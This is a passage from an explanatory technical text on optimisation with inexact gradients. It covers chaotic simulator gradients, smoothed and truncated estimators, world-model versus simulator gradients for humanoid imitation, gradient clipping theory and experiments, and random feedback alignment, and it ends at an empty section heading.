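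The exact gradient fails in long computations because they apply the same function many times. A simulator, for example, repeatedly takes the current state, such as the positions and velocities of a robot's joints, and computes the state a fraction of a second later. The Jacobian of a step is the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one. The chain rule multiplies the Jacobians of all the steps in between to find how a change at step 1 affects the loss 400 steps later. A change that grows by 10% at each step is multiplied by about 4 × 10¹⁶ overall, and one that shrinks by 10% at each step is multiplied by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, have the same problem.

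The gradient can explode even if the loss stays bounded. The rule s → 4s(1 − s) turns any number between 0 and 1 into another number between 0 and 1. The slope of the result with respect to the starting number typically doubles with each repetition, so after 30 repetitions it is around a billion. Mathematicians call this sensitivity chaos. If the loss is the final number, it stays between 0 and 1, but it rises and falls more than 500 million times as the starting number varies. The exact gradient is the slope at one point on one of these ripples. Following it in tiny steps leads to the bottom of the nearest ripple, and a larger step lands somewhere unrelated.

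Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, measured the effect in Ant, a standard task in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. The loss along a line through the policy's parameters was smooth when the simulation ran for a few steps but jagged when it ran for many. Averaging over the policy's random choices smoothed the loss again, but the variance of the gradient still grew exponentially with the number of steps. Averaging N samples only divides the variance by N, so the number of samples needed also grows exponentially. When they made the policy's initial weights a hundred times smaller, the Jacobians barely amplified small changes and the gradient stayed small. So the simulator isn't chaotic everywhere, but they warn that training tends to move towards the unstable regions.

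### Smoothing the loss

A function that Metz and colleagues use as an illustration shows what can be done about this:

0.1 sin(xw/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1.

The function is a wide bowl with ripples, and w sets how close together the ripples are. At w = 10π the ripple is 0.1 sin(10x), and its slope varies between −1.0 and 1.0, while the slope of the bowl at x = 5 is only 0.1. So at about 47% of the points near x = 5, gradient descent with the exact gradient moves away from the bottom of the bowl.

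Averaging the loss over normally distributed noise added to x, with a standard deviation of 0.3, multiplies the ripple by exp(−10² × 0.3²/2), or about 1%, and leaves the slope of the bowl unchanged. At x = 5 the smoothed slope is about 0.11, close to the bowl's own slope.

There are two ways to estimate that smoothed slope from samples. The pathwise estimate, also called the first-order or reparameterisation estimate, averages the exact derivative at randomly perturbed points. The loss-value estimate uses no derivatives. It draws a perturbation ε, computes the loss L at x + ε and x − ε, and takes ε(L(x + ε) − L(x − ε))/(2σ²), where σ is the size of the noise. Both have the right average here, but with two samples each at x = 5, the pathwise estimate has a standard deviation of 0.50 and the loss-value estimate has one of 0.24. Packing the ripples ten times closer raises the pathwise figure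 to 5.0, while the other stays near 0.25 because the loss values are no more spread out. When the ripples are widely spaced, the pathwise estimate is less noisy.

Evolution strategies, the family of search methods that Maheswaranathan and colleagues worked on, apply the loss-value estimate to all the parameters at once, so the noise grows with the number of parameters. In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) prove that when the method perturbs a robot's actions instead, the variance is at most proportional to the number of time steps times the number of action dimensions, divided by σ². This bound does not depend on the slopes of the simulator.

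Whether this counts as following a wrong gradient depends on the stated loss. If the parameters are meant to be used without noise, the smoothed loss is a surrogate. But if a policy acts at random during training, its expected reward already averages over that noise. Then a loss-value estimate such as REINFORCE targets the same gradient as backpropagation, with less variance when the simulation is chaotic. Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2019), in *PIPPS*, had noticed this problem with backpropagation in robot control, where the direction of the pathwise gradient became essentially random over long simulations. They combined the two kinds of estimate, giving more weight to the less noisy one, and in some cases improved on the pathwise gradient by a factor of a million.

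### Cutting the computation short

Truncated backpropagation avoids long products of Jacobians by cutting the run into windows and treating the state at the start of each window as a constant. The resulting bias can reverse the gradient's sign. Suppose a robot loses 1 point of reward when it crouches, but crouching lets it make a jump that earns 3 points twenty steps later. With windows of ten steps, the gradient includes the lost point but not the 3 points from the jump, so the robot learns not to crouch.

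Metz and colleagues tried different window lengths on Ant, in runs of 400 steps. With short windows, the robot typically learned to lunge a short distance and stay on its feet. Long windows and the full gradient failed every time, even after an extensive search over training settings. Only a narrow range of lengths in between produced a robot that could walk. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that uses rewards without the simulator's derivatives, easily outperformed all of these runs.

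Evolution strategies are also slow on long runs, because each update requires a full run. Truncating them to short windows speeds up the updates but brings back the same bias. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) removes this bias. Each simulated copy keeps a running total of all its perturbations since the start of the run. After each window, the method multiplies the window's loss by this total rather than by the latest perturbation alone, because the earlier ones also affected the window's starting state. This gives an unbiased estimate of the smoothed loss's gradient, as long as the parameters do not change much during the run. However, the total gets noisier as perturbations accumulate. *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (2023) reduces this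 noise by keeping one perturbation for each copy throughout the run.

| Method | What it estimates | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pathwise estimate over the full run | Smoothed gradient, unbiased if the loss has no jumps | Variance can grow exponentially with the length of the run |
| Truncated backpropagation | Biased | Misses effects that cross a window boundary |
| Evolution strategies over the full run | Smoothed gradient, unbiased | One update per run, and many samples when there are many parameters |
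| Truncated evolution strategies | Biased | Misses the same long-range effects |
| Persistent evolution strategies | Smoothed gradient, unbiased | Perturbations accumulate and add noise |
| Backpropagation through a learned model | Biased | The derivatives belong to a different system |

### Jumps that the samples miss

The pathwise estimate has the right average only if the loss has no jumps. For a step function, every sample of the gradient is zero, so the estimate misses the slope of the smoothed loss, just as backpropagation did with binary neurons. The samples also have zero variance, so the estimate looks reliable to anyone who judges it by its spread.

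Replacing the jump with a steep ramp doesn't help much. Suppose one sample in a thousand lands on the ramp, where the derivative is 1,000, and the derivative is zero for the rest. The average derivative is 1, but a batch of 100 samples is all zeros about 90% of the time. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias, because the estimator is unbiased in theory but behaves like a biased one at any practical number of samples. Simulated friction and collisions routinely produce such ramps.

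Suh and colleagues found that empirical bias leads descent to a different solution, whereas ordinary noise slows it down. In one of their examples, a ball strikes a pivoting bar, and the goal is to transfer as much momentum as possible. Following the pathwise gradient increased the transfer until the ball missed the bar, and training never recovered. The loss-value estimate included the misses, so training settled at a safe distance from the edge. In another task, one block pushes another through a simulated spring. The pathwise gradient worked better with a soft spring, but the loss-value estimate did better when the spring was a hundred times stiffer. Suh and colleagues proposed a weighted average of the two that shifts towards the loss-value estimate when they disagree by more than a set tolerance.

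*Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, April 2026) repeated these experiments and confirmed that empirical bias exists in tasks built to contain jumps. But the tolerance needed retuning for each task, with values from 0.005 to 100 million. The paper replaced it with a test that compares the spread of the loss values with the spread of the derivatives, since losses that vary a lot while the derivatives barely vary suggest a jump. A single setting of this test worked on all the constructed tasks. The stiff spring turned out to be a case of high variance, not bias.

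They then tested three standard control tasks, CartPole, Ant and Hopper, making the contacts in Ant and Hopper 10 and 50 times stiffer than usual. The method of Suh and colleagues did no better than weighting each estimate by the inverse of its measured variance. Calculating these weights separately for every time step and action gave the best results on Ant and Hopper, without any test for jumps. On common benchmarks, then, it seems that noise is a bigger obstacle than hidden jumps, which matter mainly in tasks designed around them.

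### Four ways to lose a useful gradient

In *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (November 2026), Shu, Huang and colleagues surveyed differentiable physics and separated four mechanisms that people often lump together as "bad gradients". They demonstrated each one on small chains of masses and springs.

Many simulators find each new state by solving equations through repeated approximation. Non-convergence bias arises when the solver stops early but the backward pass assumes it reached the exact solution. With very stiff springs and ten or fewer rounds of approximation, the resulting gradient was nearly perpendicular to the derivative of what the program had computed.

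How much this matters depends on the target shape the chain has to match. Shu and colleagues fitted the stiffness of the springs to a target, using four solver rounds per step. When the target came from a fully solved simulation, the exact gradient left 0.2% of the initial loss and the mismatched one left 46%. When the target came from the same four-round solver, the two did about equally well, although the typical angle between them was about 50 degrees. With 32 rounds per step and a target that no stiffness could reach, the mismatched gradient ended with a loss about 2% lower than the exact one in all 40 runs.

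Horizon-induced ill-conditioning is the growth or decay of Jacobian products as the run gets longer. In the chain, it also made the gradient's direction depend on numerical precision. Shu and colleagues computed the same gradient in ordinary and double precision. After 20 steps the two agreed almost perfectly, but after 320 steps the cosine of the angle between them had fallen to 0.48. At 80 steps the cosine was already 0.79, yet the loss differed by only about two parts in ten thousand. The length of the gradient looked normal throughout, so a check for exploding gradients would have missed the problem. The usual remedy is a shorter window.

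Chaos and variance amplification make individual gradients scatter even when the average loss is well behaved. A chain bouncing between two walls showed a milder form of this scatter. Among launches that differed by one part in a million, the spread of the gradients grew about seventyfold between 40 and 1,300 steps. The spread did not grow when there was only one wall, which the chain hit once and then left. Shu and colleagues do not call this chaos, because they did not measure whether nearby trajectories separate exponentially.

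Contact-induced gradient collapse occurs when simulated objects don't touch. If the reward depends on hitting a wall and the chain is too slow to reach it, a slightly faster launch doesn't change the reward, so the gradient is zero. One remedy is to keep realistic contact in the forward simulation but differentiate a softer version, which gives a surrogate gradient like the straight-through estimator. In one of the survey's examples, researchers trained a four-legged robot by running a full simulator forwards but differentiating a model of a single rigid body. The resulting policy worked on the real robot. As with spiking networks, the substituted direction need not be the gradient of any function.

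### A learned model against the simulator itself

Another remedy is to train a network, called a world model, to imitate the simulator, and then backpropagate through the network. The world model is smooth, so its derivatives are bounded, but they are the derivatives of the imitation, not the simulator. When the policy is also run inside the world model during training, the reward from those runs is a surrogate loss.

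For a while, training a policy through a learned world model seemed to work better than using the simulator's true derivatives. *PWM* (2024) compared this approach with SHAC, a standard method that differentiates the simulator itself over short windows and uses a learned critic to predict the reward beyond each window. Across five tasks with ten seeds each, the world model led to higher rewards, which *PWM* attributes to a smoother loss. The two methods did not use equal compute, because the world models had been trained in advance.

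The strongest result came in October 2026, when *SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to imitate recorded human movements. Training with derivatives taken through a world model scored 0.82, where 1 is perfect imitation, within 1.2 hours on one GPU. PPO, trained in the ordinary simulator, reached 0.60 on one GPU and 0.72 on eight after 18 hours. PPO trained inside the same world model needed about 64 times as many simulated steps to reach its best score, so the derivatives contributed to the gain and the model's speed cannot explain all of it. *SuperMimic* did not test the derivatives of the simulator itself.

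Lu and Chen (2026), in *∇Mimic*, did so in the same month, and the ranking reversed. To see how the two kinds of gradient differ, they first ran one policy in the simulator and computed the gradient with respect to the robot's action twice at every recorded state, once with the simulator's Jacobians and once with those of a world model. The two nearly agreed on most samples, with a median cosine of 0.90 to 0.91 overall and 0.96 to 0.98 for the smallest tenth of the gradients. Among the largest 0.1% of the exact gradients, the median cosine fell to between 0.39 and 0.67, the world model's gradient was typically less than half as long as the exact one, and some pairs pointed in opposite directions.

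These rare samples arise when the robot's feet almost touch. The direction in which the feet would push each other apart changes faster and faster as the gap closes, so its derivative has no upper limit. In one case, with the feet crossed and nearly parallel, a single control step multiplied the gradient by up to 3.6 × 10⁸.

One such sample is enough to stop SHAC. All three of its runs in the new simulator ended within four minutes, when the gradient hit SHAC's built-in length limit. Their average score was 0.38. In the update that ended one run, SHAC averaged 131,072 samples, one of which was 2.2 billion times as long as the median. Even if all the others had the median length and pointed the same way, that sample would be about 17,000 times as long as their sum. Shrinking the averaged gradient doesn't help, because it keeps the bad sample's direction and makes the other samples' contribution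 negligible. This may also be why Metz and colleagues found no clipping threshold that worked on Ant.

∇Mimic instead limits each sample before averaging. If a sample's action gradient is longer than three times the batch median, the method shortens it to that limit and keeps its direction. It then uses the clipped gradients to compute targets, which are slightly better actions at a fixed typical distance from the old ones, and trains the policy to output them over several small steps. The clipping and the fixed typical distance together bound how far any one sample can move its own target.

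The table shows the highest level at which each method settled and the training time it needed to reach each of three scores. For PPO, the table gives the average score at the end of a six-hour run instead of a settled level. InstantTrack is an improved open-source version of SuperMimic's method. All the methods learned the same 40 movement clips under the same physics and were timed on the same type of GPU.

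| Method | Source of the gradient | Final level | Minutes to 0.721 | Minutes to 0.866 | Minutes to 0.890 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∇Mimic | Simulator, clipped per sample | 0.929 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 17 |
| InstantTrack | World model | 0.890 | 1.5 | 33 | 155 |
| SuperMimic's released code | World model | 0.838 | 16 | never | never |
| PPO | Rewards only | 0.721 | 298 | never | never |

SuperMimic reached 0.866 after three hours, in a simulation where the robot's limbs could pass through each other. With a looser limit, SHAC kept learning and reached 0.820 after three hours, so even crudely handled simulator gradients were eventually useful.

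Not all of this lead comes from the gradient, because ∇Mimic also changed the network, the optimiser, the length of the windows and the way the policy expresses its actions. An earlier version, closer to SuperMimic in most of these respects, still beat SuperMimic's code, but by much less. It reached 0.82 in 29 minutes rather than 46, and scored 0.870 against 0.847 after three hours. Lu and Chen also compared single steps after an hour of training, and found that a step along InstantTrack's clipped gradient achieved 95 to 97% of the improvement from an equal step along the exact one. Adding ∇Mimic's clipping and action targets to InstantTrack lowered its two-hour score from 0.879 to 0.845.

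Speed was the other obstacle. Lu and Chen wrote a new simulator for this one robot that computes a step and its gradient about 12 times as fast as the best existing alternative. With the older simulator, the same algorithm learned equally well per update but took more than four times as long. It would have needed about two hours to reach 0.82, and the world model would have done better at equal compute. The task also suits exact gradients because every step of the motion has its own reward. If the reward came many seconds later, the windows would have to be longer, and the extreme samples grow with every step of backpropagation, whichever model supplies the Jacobians.

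The best-performing gradient is also wrong, because clipping changes between 9 and 21% of the samples in each update, and the average of clipped samples is not the exact gradient. It can have the opposite sign. If five samples are 1, 1, 1, 1 and −100, their average is −19.2, but clipping at three times the median length changes the last one to −3 and the average to 0.2. This bias is harmful if the large samples carry information about the loss. Here they mostly reflected chance details of contact geometry, and without clipping all three runs of the main version at that stage diverged. The exact threshold mattered far less, since limits of 1, 10 or 30 times the median lowered the final score by at most 0.02.

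Making the gradient more exact in other respects did not help. The new simulator normally freezes two derivatives near the worst contact events and simplifies the derivative for motors at their maximum force. Training with the exact derivatives, but still with clipping, gave 0.867 after an hour and a half, compared with 0.869 with the simplifications.

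## When does clipping gradients help?

∇Mimic shortened extreme gradients one sample at a time instead of shortening their average. Both operations go by the name of gradient clipping. For a threshold c, clipping replaces a gradient g with

clip(g) = min(1, c/|g|) g.

A gradient no longer than c stays as it is, and a longer one keeps its direction but shrinks to length c. Batch clipping averages the gradients in a minibatch and then clips the average. Per-sample clipping clips each example's gradient first and then averages. (The ratio clipping in PPO and in GRPO, a method for training language models, is a different rule, which limits changes in an output's probability.)

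Tomáš Mikolov proposed gradient clipping in 2012 for recurrent networks, whose gradients can explode, as the previous section explains. It later became standard in training language models. Per-sample clipping comes from differential privacy, where it limits how much any one person's data can change the model, and the training program then adds random noise. Until recently, few people used it for anything else.

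### When curvature grows with the gradient

The descent inequality assumes one ceiling L on the curvature everywhere. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*, measured the curvature while training an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, as a language model. The curvature varied enormously, and it was largest where the gradient was longest. They therefore proposed a looser condition, (L0, L1)-smoothness:

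|∇²f(x)| ≤ L0 + L1|∇f(x)|,

where the left-hand side is the largest curvature in any direction at x. Setting L1 = 0 gives the ordinary condition back.

A safe step size is roughly one divided by the curvature. Where the gradient is large, that is about 1/(L1|∇f|), so each step should move the parameters a distance of about 1/L1, however steep the loss is. Clipping does the same by capping the distance at ηc.

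For example, f(x) = ½(eˣ + e⁻ˣ) satisfies the condition with L0 = L1 = 1. At x = 10.5 its slope is about 18,000, and any fixed step size above 0.0012 overshoots so far that the loss rises. A step size of 0.001 is safe, but near the minimum at zero it shrinks x by only 0.1% per step, so getting within 0.01 of zero takes about 5,300 steps. With the gradient clipped at 1 and a step size of 1, x falls by 1 per step to 0.5, and two more steps bring it within 0.00001 of zero, for a total of 12 steps.

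Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let Δ be the gap between the starting loss and a lower limit on the loss, and let M be the length of the longest gradient at any point where the loss is no higher than at the start. To reach a gradient no longer than ε, clipped gradient descent needs at most

20L0Δ/ε² + 20 max(1, L1²)Δ/L0

steps. Whatever fixed step size someone picks, there is a function in the same class that requires at least about L1MΔ/(8ε²(log M + 1)) steps. M appears only in the second expression, so a bad enough starting point makes the fixed step slower by any factor. This comparison is for exact gradients. With noise, Zhang and colleagues have upper bounds for both methods but no lower bound specific to SGD.

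Their experiments support the condition better for text than for images. The LSTM trained with clipping had the lowest validation loss, and its training loss fell fastest. In ResNet20, a small image network, curvature and gradient length were correlated only with clipping and a large step size, not under the usual training recipe. They argue that clipping lets training cross sharply curved regions, while unclipped training needs steps so small that it never enters them. Clipped training reached 95.2% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, but SGD with momentum (a running average of past gradients) did equally well.

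On this account, clipping is a rule for choosing the step size. Clipping doesn't change the direction of an exact gradient, so descent can still reach a stationary point. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) shows that with exact gradients, the threshold c matters mostly at the start, because clipping has no effect once the gradient is shorter than c.

### Rare, very large gradients

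Clipping also helps when gradient noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are common enough to make the variance very large or even infinite. Suppose the true gradient is 1, and a sampled gradient equals 1 in 98% of cases, 101 in 1% and −99 in 1%. The average is 1, but the mean square is 201. Clipping at 1 turns these values into 1, 1 and −1, which reduces the average by 2%, to 0.98, and the mean square by more than 99%, to 1.

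With the best step size, the descent inequality guarantees a drop in expected loss proportional to the square of the average gradient divided by the gradient's mean square. If clipping multiplies the average gradient by μ and the mean square by ν, it multiplies the guaranteed drop by μ²/ν, which is 193 here. *To Clip or not to Clip* (Marshall, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proves that this ratio determines exactly whether clipping helps in linear regression on very many normally distributed inputs, with each example used once. If μ²/ν exceeds 1 at some point in training, clipping with suitable step sizes ends with a lower loss than SGD; otherwise, it cannot beat SGD with a well-chosen step size.

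For normally distributed noise, the ratio never exceeds 1. Here μ is the probability that a sample stays below the threshold, and very tight clipping lowers the ratio to 2/π, about 0.64. If the noise is usually zero and occasionally large, clipping helps once the loss is low enough. SGD without clipping does not converge under Cauchy noise, which has infinite variance. Marshall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found roughly normal gradient noise in an image network trained on ImageNet and heavy-tailed noise in the language model BERT. That difference fits the popularity of clipping in language modelling.

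### How clipping moves the minimum

The noise in the last example was symmetric around the true gradient. When it isn't, clipping can change the direction of the average update as well as its length. For example, the mean of ½(x − ξ)², where ξ is 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, has its minimum at x = 1. The gradient for one sample is x − ξ, and the average gradient is x − 1. At the minimum, the sample gradient is 1 when ξ = 0 and −9 when ξ = 10, and these average to zero when weighted by their probabilities.

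At x = 1, per-sample clipping at 1 cuts the size of the gradient from each ten from 9 to 1. For x between 0 and 1, the average clipped gradient is 0.9x − 0.1, so x settles at 1/9. Between 1/9 and 1, the average clipped gradient has the opposite sign to the exact gradient, so every expected step increases the stated loss. The loss is 4.90 at x = 1/9, compared with 4.50 at the minimum.

The clipped update is the exact gradient of a surrogate loss, the mean Huber loss. The Huber loss of an error r is ½r² when |r| is at most B and B(|r| − ½B) beyond that, so it grows quadratically and then linearly. Its slope is r clipped at B, so per-sample clipping at 1 minimises the mean Huber loss with B = 1. *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024) explains that the same holds for linear regression in general, except that each example has its own B, equal to the clipping threshold divided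 by the length of that example's input.

Whether 1/9 is a better answer than 1 depends on where the tens came from. If they are typing errors and the true value is always 0, clipping cuts the error from 1 to 0.11. If they are real and the developer wants the average, clipping gives an answer that is 0.89 too low. The gradients are the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell from the training run which one applies. This matters for rare groups of people or objects, since Koloskova and colleagues cite measurements showing that classes with few examples have longer gradients.

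Batch clipping causes less bias here because it averages the gradients before clipping them. With minibatches of ten and the same threshold of 1, x settles at about 0.88, and it settles at 1 when each batch contains the whole data set.

### Can the bias be avoided?

Koloskova and colleagues prove that no fixed clipping threshold c works for every problem. For gradient noise with variance at most σ² and any c up to 2σ, they construct a loss on which clipped SGD can come to rest only where the exact gradient has size at least σ/12. For larger c, the bound is σ²/(6c). Smaller steps do not lower these bounds, and clipped SGD does reach them up to a constant factor. They use a two-valued quadratic like the one above.

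Raising the threshold to c = 9 removes the bias for the zeros and tens, which balance at x = 1 again. But the same threshold causes bias if the tens are replaced by a value of 30 that occurs once in a hundred samples. The variance barely changes, from 9 to 8.9, while the exact minimum moves to 0.3 and training with clipping settles at 0.09. The variance alone isn't enough to choose a safe threshold, because it doesn't determine how large the rarest samples are.

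Papers from 2026 prove exact convergence under stronger assumptions. Mukherjee and Liu (2026), in *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping*, assume that no sampled gradient differs from the true one by more than a fixed amount s. If the clipping threshold c is above s and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the gradient converges to zero with probability one, even when the program adds random noise for privacy. After allowing for its capped length, the average clipped gradient keeps at least a fraction 1 − s/c of the movement in the true gradient's direction. In the example with tens, s is 9. But a single extreme example in the data determines s, and a threshold that high may remove little of the noise.

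*Avoiding Bias in Clipped SGD for Overparameterized Models under Generalized Smoothness* (Lobanov and Koloskova, 2026) assumes instead that the model can fit every example. Specifically, it assumes that the mean squared length of the sampled gradients is at most ρ times the squared length of the true gradient, for some constant ρ. Every example's gradient is then zero whenever the true gradient is zero, so there is nothing to clip at the solution. Under this condition, batch clipping with at least 72(ρ − 1) examples per batch converges about as fast as clipping the exact gradient, for any threshold. A large image network that fits all its training labels may come close to meeting this condition. The example with zeros and tens doesn't meet it, because no x fits both. If noise of variance σ² remains at the solution, the error bound keeps a term of order σ/√B + σ²/(cB), where B is now the batch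 size, so larger batches reduce the error.

A third result allows infinite variance. Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, assume only that the average of |g|ᵖ is finite for some p between 1 and 2. They clip the gradient of the k-th example in a batch of n at a threshold proportional to k^(1/p), so the threshold is higher for later examples. The mean squared error of the resulting gradient estimate, bias included, shrinks in proportion to n^(−2(p−1)/p). For p = 1.5, a batch 1,000 times larger cuts the error a hundredfold, whereas the mean squared error of a plain average may be infinite. With large enough batches, the number of samples the method needs is within a constant factor of the known lower limit. In their image experiments, though, a constant threshold, which the theorem does not cover, worked slightly better than the growing one.

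### Experiments with per-sample clipping

Nobile and Grohs trained AlexNet, an older image network, on the 100-class data set CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs. They used momentum with all three methods and tuned the step size and threshold on a coarse grid.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 81.0% | 58.0% | 119 |
| Batch clipping | 81.2% | 58.8% | 122 |
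| Per-sample clipping | 88.9% | 64.6% | 162 |

Per-sample clipping kept its advantage when training time was equal. After 119 minutes, it had a validation accuracy of 64.4%, against 58.9% without clipping. Batch clipping made little difference because only 0.13% of the batch gradients exceeded its threshold, and lower thresholds did not help. In a typical batch, about 11 of the 64 examples had gradients above the per-sample threshold. Nobile and Grohs suggest that a few outliers had been making the updates noisy. Per-sample clipping also raised training accuracy, which supports their explanation. However, Nobile and Grohs tried step sizes ten times apart, so a finer search might narrow the gap.

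The results for language models are much weaker. On GPT-2, Nobile and Grohs found that the gains from per-sample clipping did not make up for its extra computing time. Programs often split a large batch into small pieces to save memory, add up the gradients and clip once at the end. As a compromise, Nobile and Grohs then clipped each piece separately, which lowered the final validation loss of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by between 0.006 and 0.009 at each of three learning rates. Raising the learning rate from the lowest of the three to the highest lowered the loss by 0.057. Both methods did best at the highest rate, so neither had reached its best setting.

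Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy*, found that per-sample clipping can make test-time adaptation more accurate. Test-time adaptation updates a trained model on the unlabelled images it receives in use, for example by making its predictions more confident. Li and colleagues wanted to make this private, which requires per-sample clipping and added noise, and they expected to lose accuracy. On a stream of ImageNet photos with 15 kinds of corruption, clipping without the noise raised the accuracy of the simplest method, Tent, from 60.8% to 64.9%, averaged over five seeds. Four more elaborate methods gained between 0.1 and 1.7 points. Batch clipping gave Tent between 57.5% and 59.8%, below its unclipped accuracy. The loss here rewards confidence whether or not the prediction is right, so there is little reason to want its exact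 gradient.

Clipping can also worsen the stated loss while improving the real objective. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) deliberately mislabels part of the training data and estimates gradients from loss values alone. With clipping, training loss was consistently higher, but test accuracy was also higher as long as fewer than about half the labels were wrong. The mislabelled examples exceeded the clipping threshold much more often than the others, just as the tens did.

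Clipping the parameter gradient is not enough to make a classifier robust to wrong labels, according to a finding by Menon and colleagues cited in both *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) and *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022). A clipped outlier still contributes a gradient of size c, however extreme it is, which is why the Huber answer above is 1/9 and not 0. Menon and colleagues instead clip the gradient with respect to the predicted probability. The loss then becomes nearly flat for examples whose labels the model confidently contradicts, so their influence shrinks toward zero.

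### Normalised and sign-based updates

Normalised gradient descent divides every gradient by its length, usually after adding a small constant β to the length to avoid dividing by zero. Zhang and colleagues show that, with matching settings, its step size is always within a factor of two of the step size under clipping, so their results for exact gradients apply to both methods. A sign-based update goes further and replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1.

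In the example with zeros and tens, taking the sign of each sample's gradient moves x to 0, the median of the data. Clipping each gradient at c moves x to c/9 for any c up to 9, so raising the threshold moves the result from the median to the mean. Li and colleagues got their best result for Tent near the median end of this range, with a threshold so low that every image's gradient exceeded it and was clipped to the same length.

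Adam looks similar because it divides a running average of each gradient entry by the square root of a running average of that entry's square, which gives a result close to the sign when the gradient is steady. But Adam averages the gradients before it divides, and with the usual settings the newest gradient has a weight of only 0.001 in the denominator. In the example, it therefore settles very near 1, the mean, when the steps are small. Because the denominator changes slowly, a single extreme gradient can also disrupt training for many steps. If an entry has been 1 for a long time and is 1,000 once, that step is about three times the normal size, and a hundred steps later Adam's steps are still only about 3% of normal. Clipping the extreme gradient before Adam averages it prevents both the oversized step and the small steps that follow.

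Li and colleagues compared Adam with per-sample clipping, tuning the learning rate for each combination. On the continuous stream of corrupted images, Adam raised Tent's accuracy from 60.8% to 62.2%, and adding per-sample clipping to Adam raised it to 64.5%. When they reset the model before each kind of corruption, Adam lowered the accuracy from 63.0% to 57.4%, while clipping without Adam raised it to 68.0%.

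## Can random feedback do the work of backpropagation?

Feedback alignment departs further from the true gradient than clipping, which changes the gradient's length, or a surrogate, which replaces the derivative of one step whose true derivative is unhelpful for training. In the backward pass, it replaces the network's own weights with fixed random numbers, yet small networks trained this way can learn about as well as with backpropagation.

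Consider a network with two layers and no nonlinear function between them. The first layer turns the input x into hidden activity h = W₀x, and the second turns that into the output y = Wh. Let e be the target minus the output, and let the loss be half the squared length of e. A step along the exact gradient is then

ΔW = η e hᵀ and ΔW₀ = η (Wᵀe) xᵀ,

where ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places. The second layer needs only the error and its own input. The first layer also needs to know how much each hidden unit contributed to the error, which backpropagation works out by sending e back through Wᵀ.

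*Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2014) replaces Wᵀ with a fixed random matrix B, so the first-layer update becomes ΔW₀ = η (Be) xᵀ. The update for W stays exact. By the descent inequality, the first-layer update helps if Be lies within 90 degrees of Wᵀe. In a large network, Be starts out at about 90 degrees to Wᵀe because B is random, so the update is almost useless at first.

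### How the forward weights come to match the feedback

The update becomes useful because W adapts to B. Suppose each layer is a single number, the input and target are both 1, both weights start at 0, B is 1 and the step size is 0.1. The first step raises W₀ to 0.1 but leaves W at 0 because the hidden activity is still zero. The second step raises W₀ to 0.2 and W to 0.01. If B is −1 instead, W₀ moves to −0.1 and W then moves to −0.01. In both cases W takes the sign of B. With small steps, training ends at about W₀ = 1.26 and W = 0.79 for B = 1, and at the negatives of these values for B = −1. The product of W₀ and W is 1 in both cases, so the output matches the target.

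B affects W₀ through the first-layer update, and W₀ affects W through the hidden activity. *Implicit Regularization in Feedback Alignment Learning Mechanisms for Neural Networks* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2024) proves an exact version of this for ReLU networks trained in very small steps. For each hidden unit, the inner product of its outgoing weights and its feedback weights changes by half the change in the squared length of its incoming weights. In the example, WB = W₀²/2 throughout. As a unit's incoming weights grow during training, its outgoing weights must therefore agree more with its feedback weights.

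Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, trained only the hidden-layer weights W₀, then only the output weights W, then only W₀ again. Learning in the hidden layer became effective in the third phase, after the random feedback weights B had influenced W.

Two variants are common. Direct feedback alignment, which Arild Nøkland introduced in 2016, sends the output error straight to every hidden layer through a separate random matrix, so no layer has to wait for the one above it. Sign-symmetric feedback copies the sign of each forward weight but not its size.

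### Results in small networks

Lillicrap and colleagues first trained a linear network with 30 inputs, 20 hidden units and 10 outputs. Feedback alignment reduced the loss as quickly as backpropagation did. The angle between the two methods' hidden-layer updates began near 90 degrees and soon shrank, though it never reached zero. Training only the output layer hardly reduced the loss, so the hidden layer was learning something useful from the random feedback.

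They then trained a network with 1,000 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. Over 20 runs, the average test error was 2.1% with feedback alignment and 2.4% with backpropagation. Removing half the entries of W and B at random raised feedback alignment's error to 2.4%.

The difference of 0.3 points shows only that the two methods are about equally good. It is weak evidence that feedback alignment is better, because the methods were not tuned separately. Lillicrap and colleagues chose the learning rate and the size of the initial weights to suit backpropagation, and used the same values for feedback alignment. They chose the size of B by hand, and stopped both methods when backpropagation began to overfit on the test set.

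In theory, random feedback might do better than backpropagation. When the linear network started from small weights, W came to resemble the pseudoinverse of B, the closest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. If B were exactly the pseudoinverse of W, the hidden-layer update would follow the Gauss–Newton method. This method approximates Newton's method, which let the wrong direction outperform the true gradient in the valley example. In larger networks, however, this possible advantage has not made random feedback competitive.

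### Learning without useful feedback

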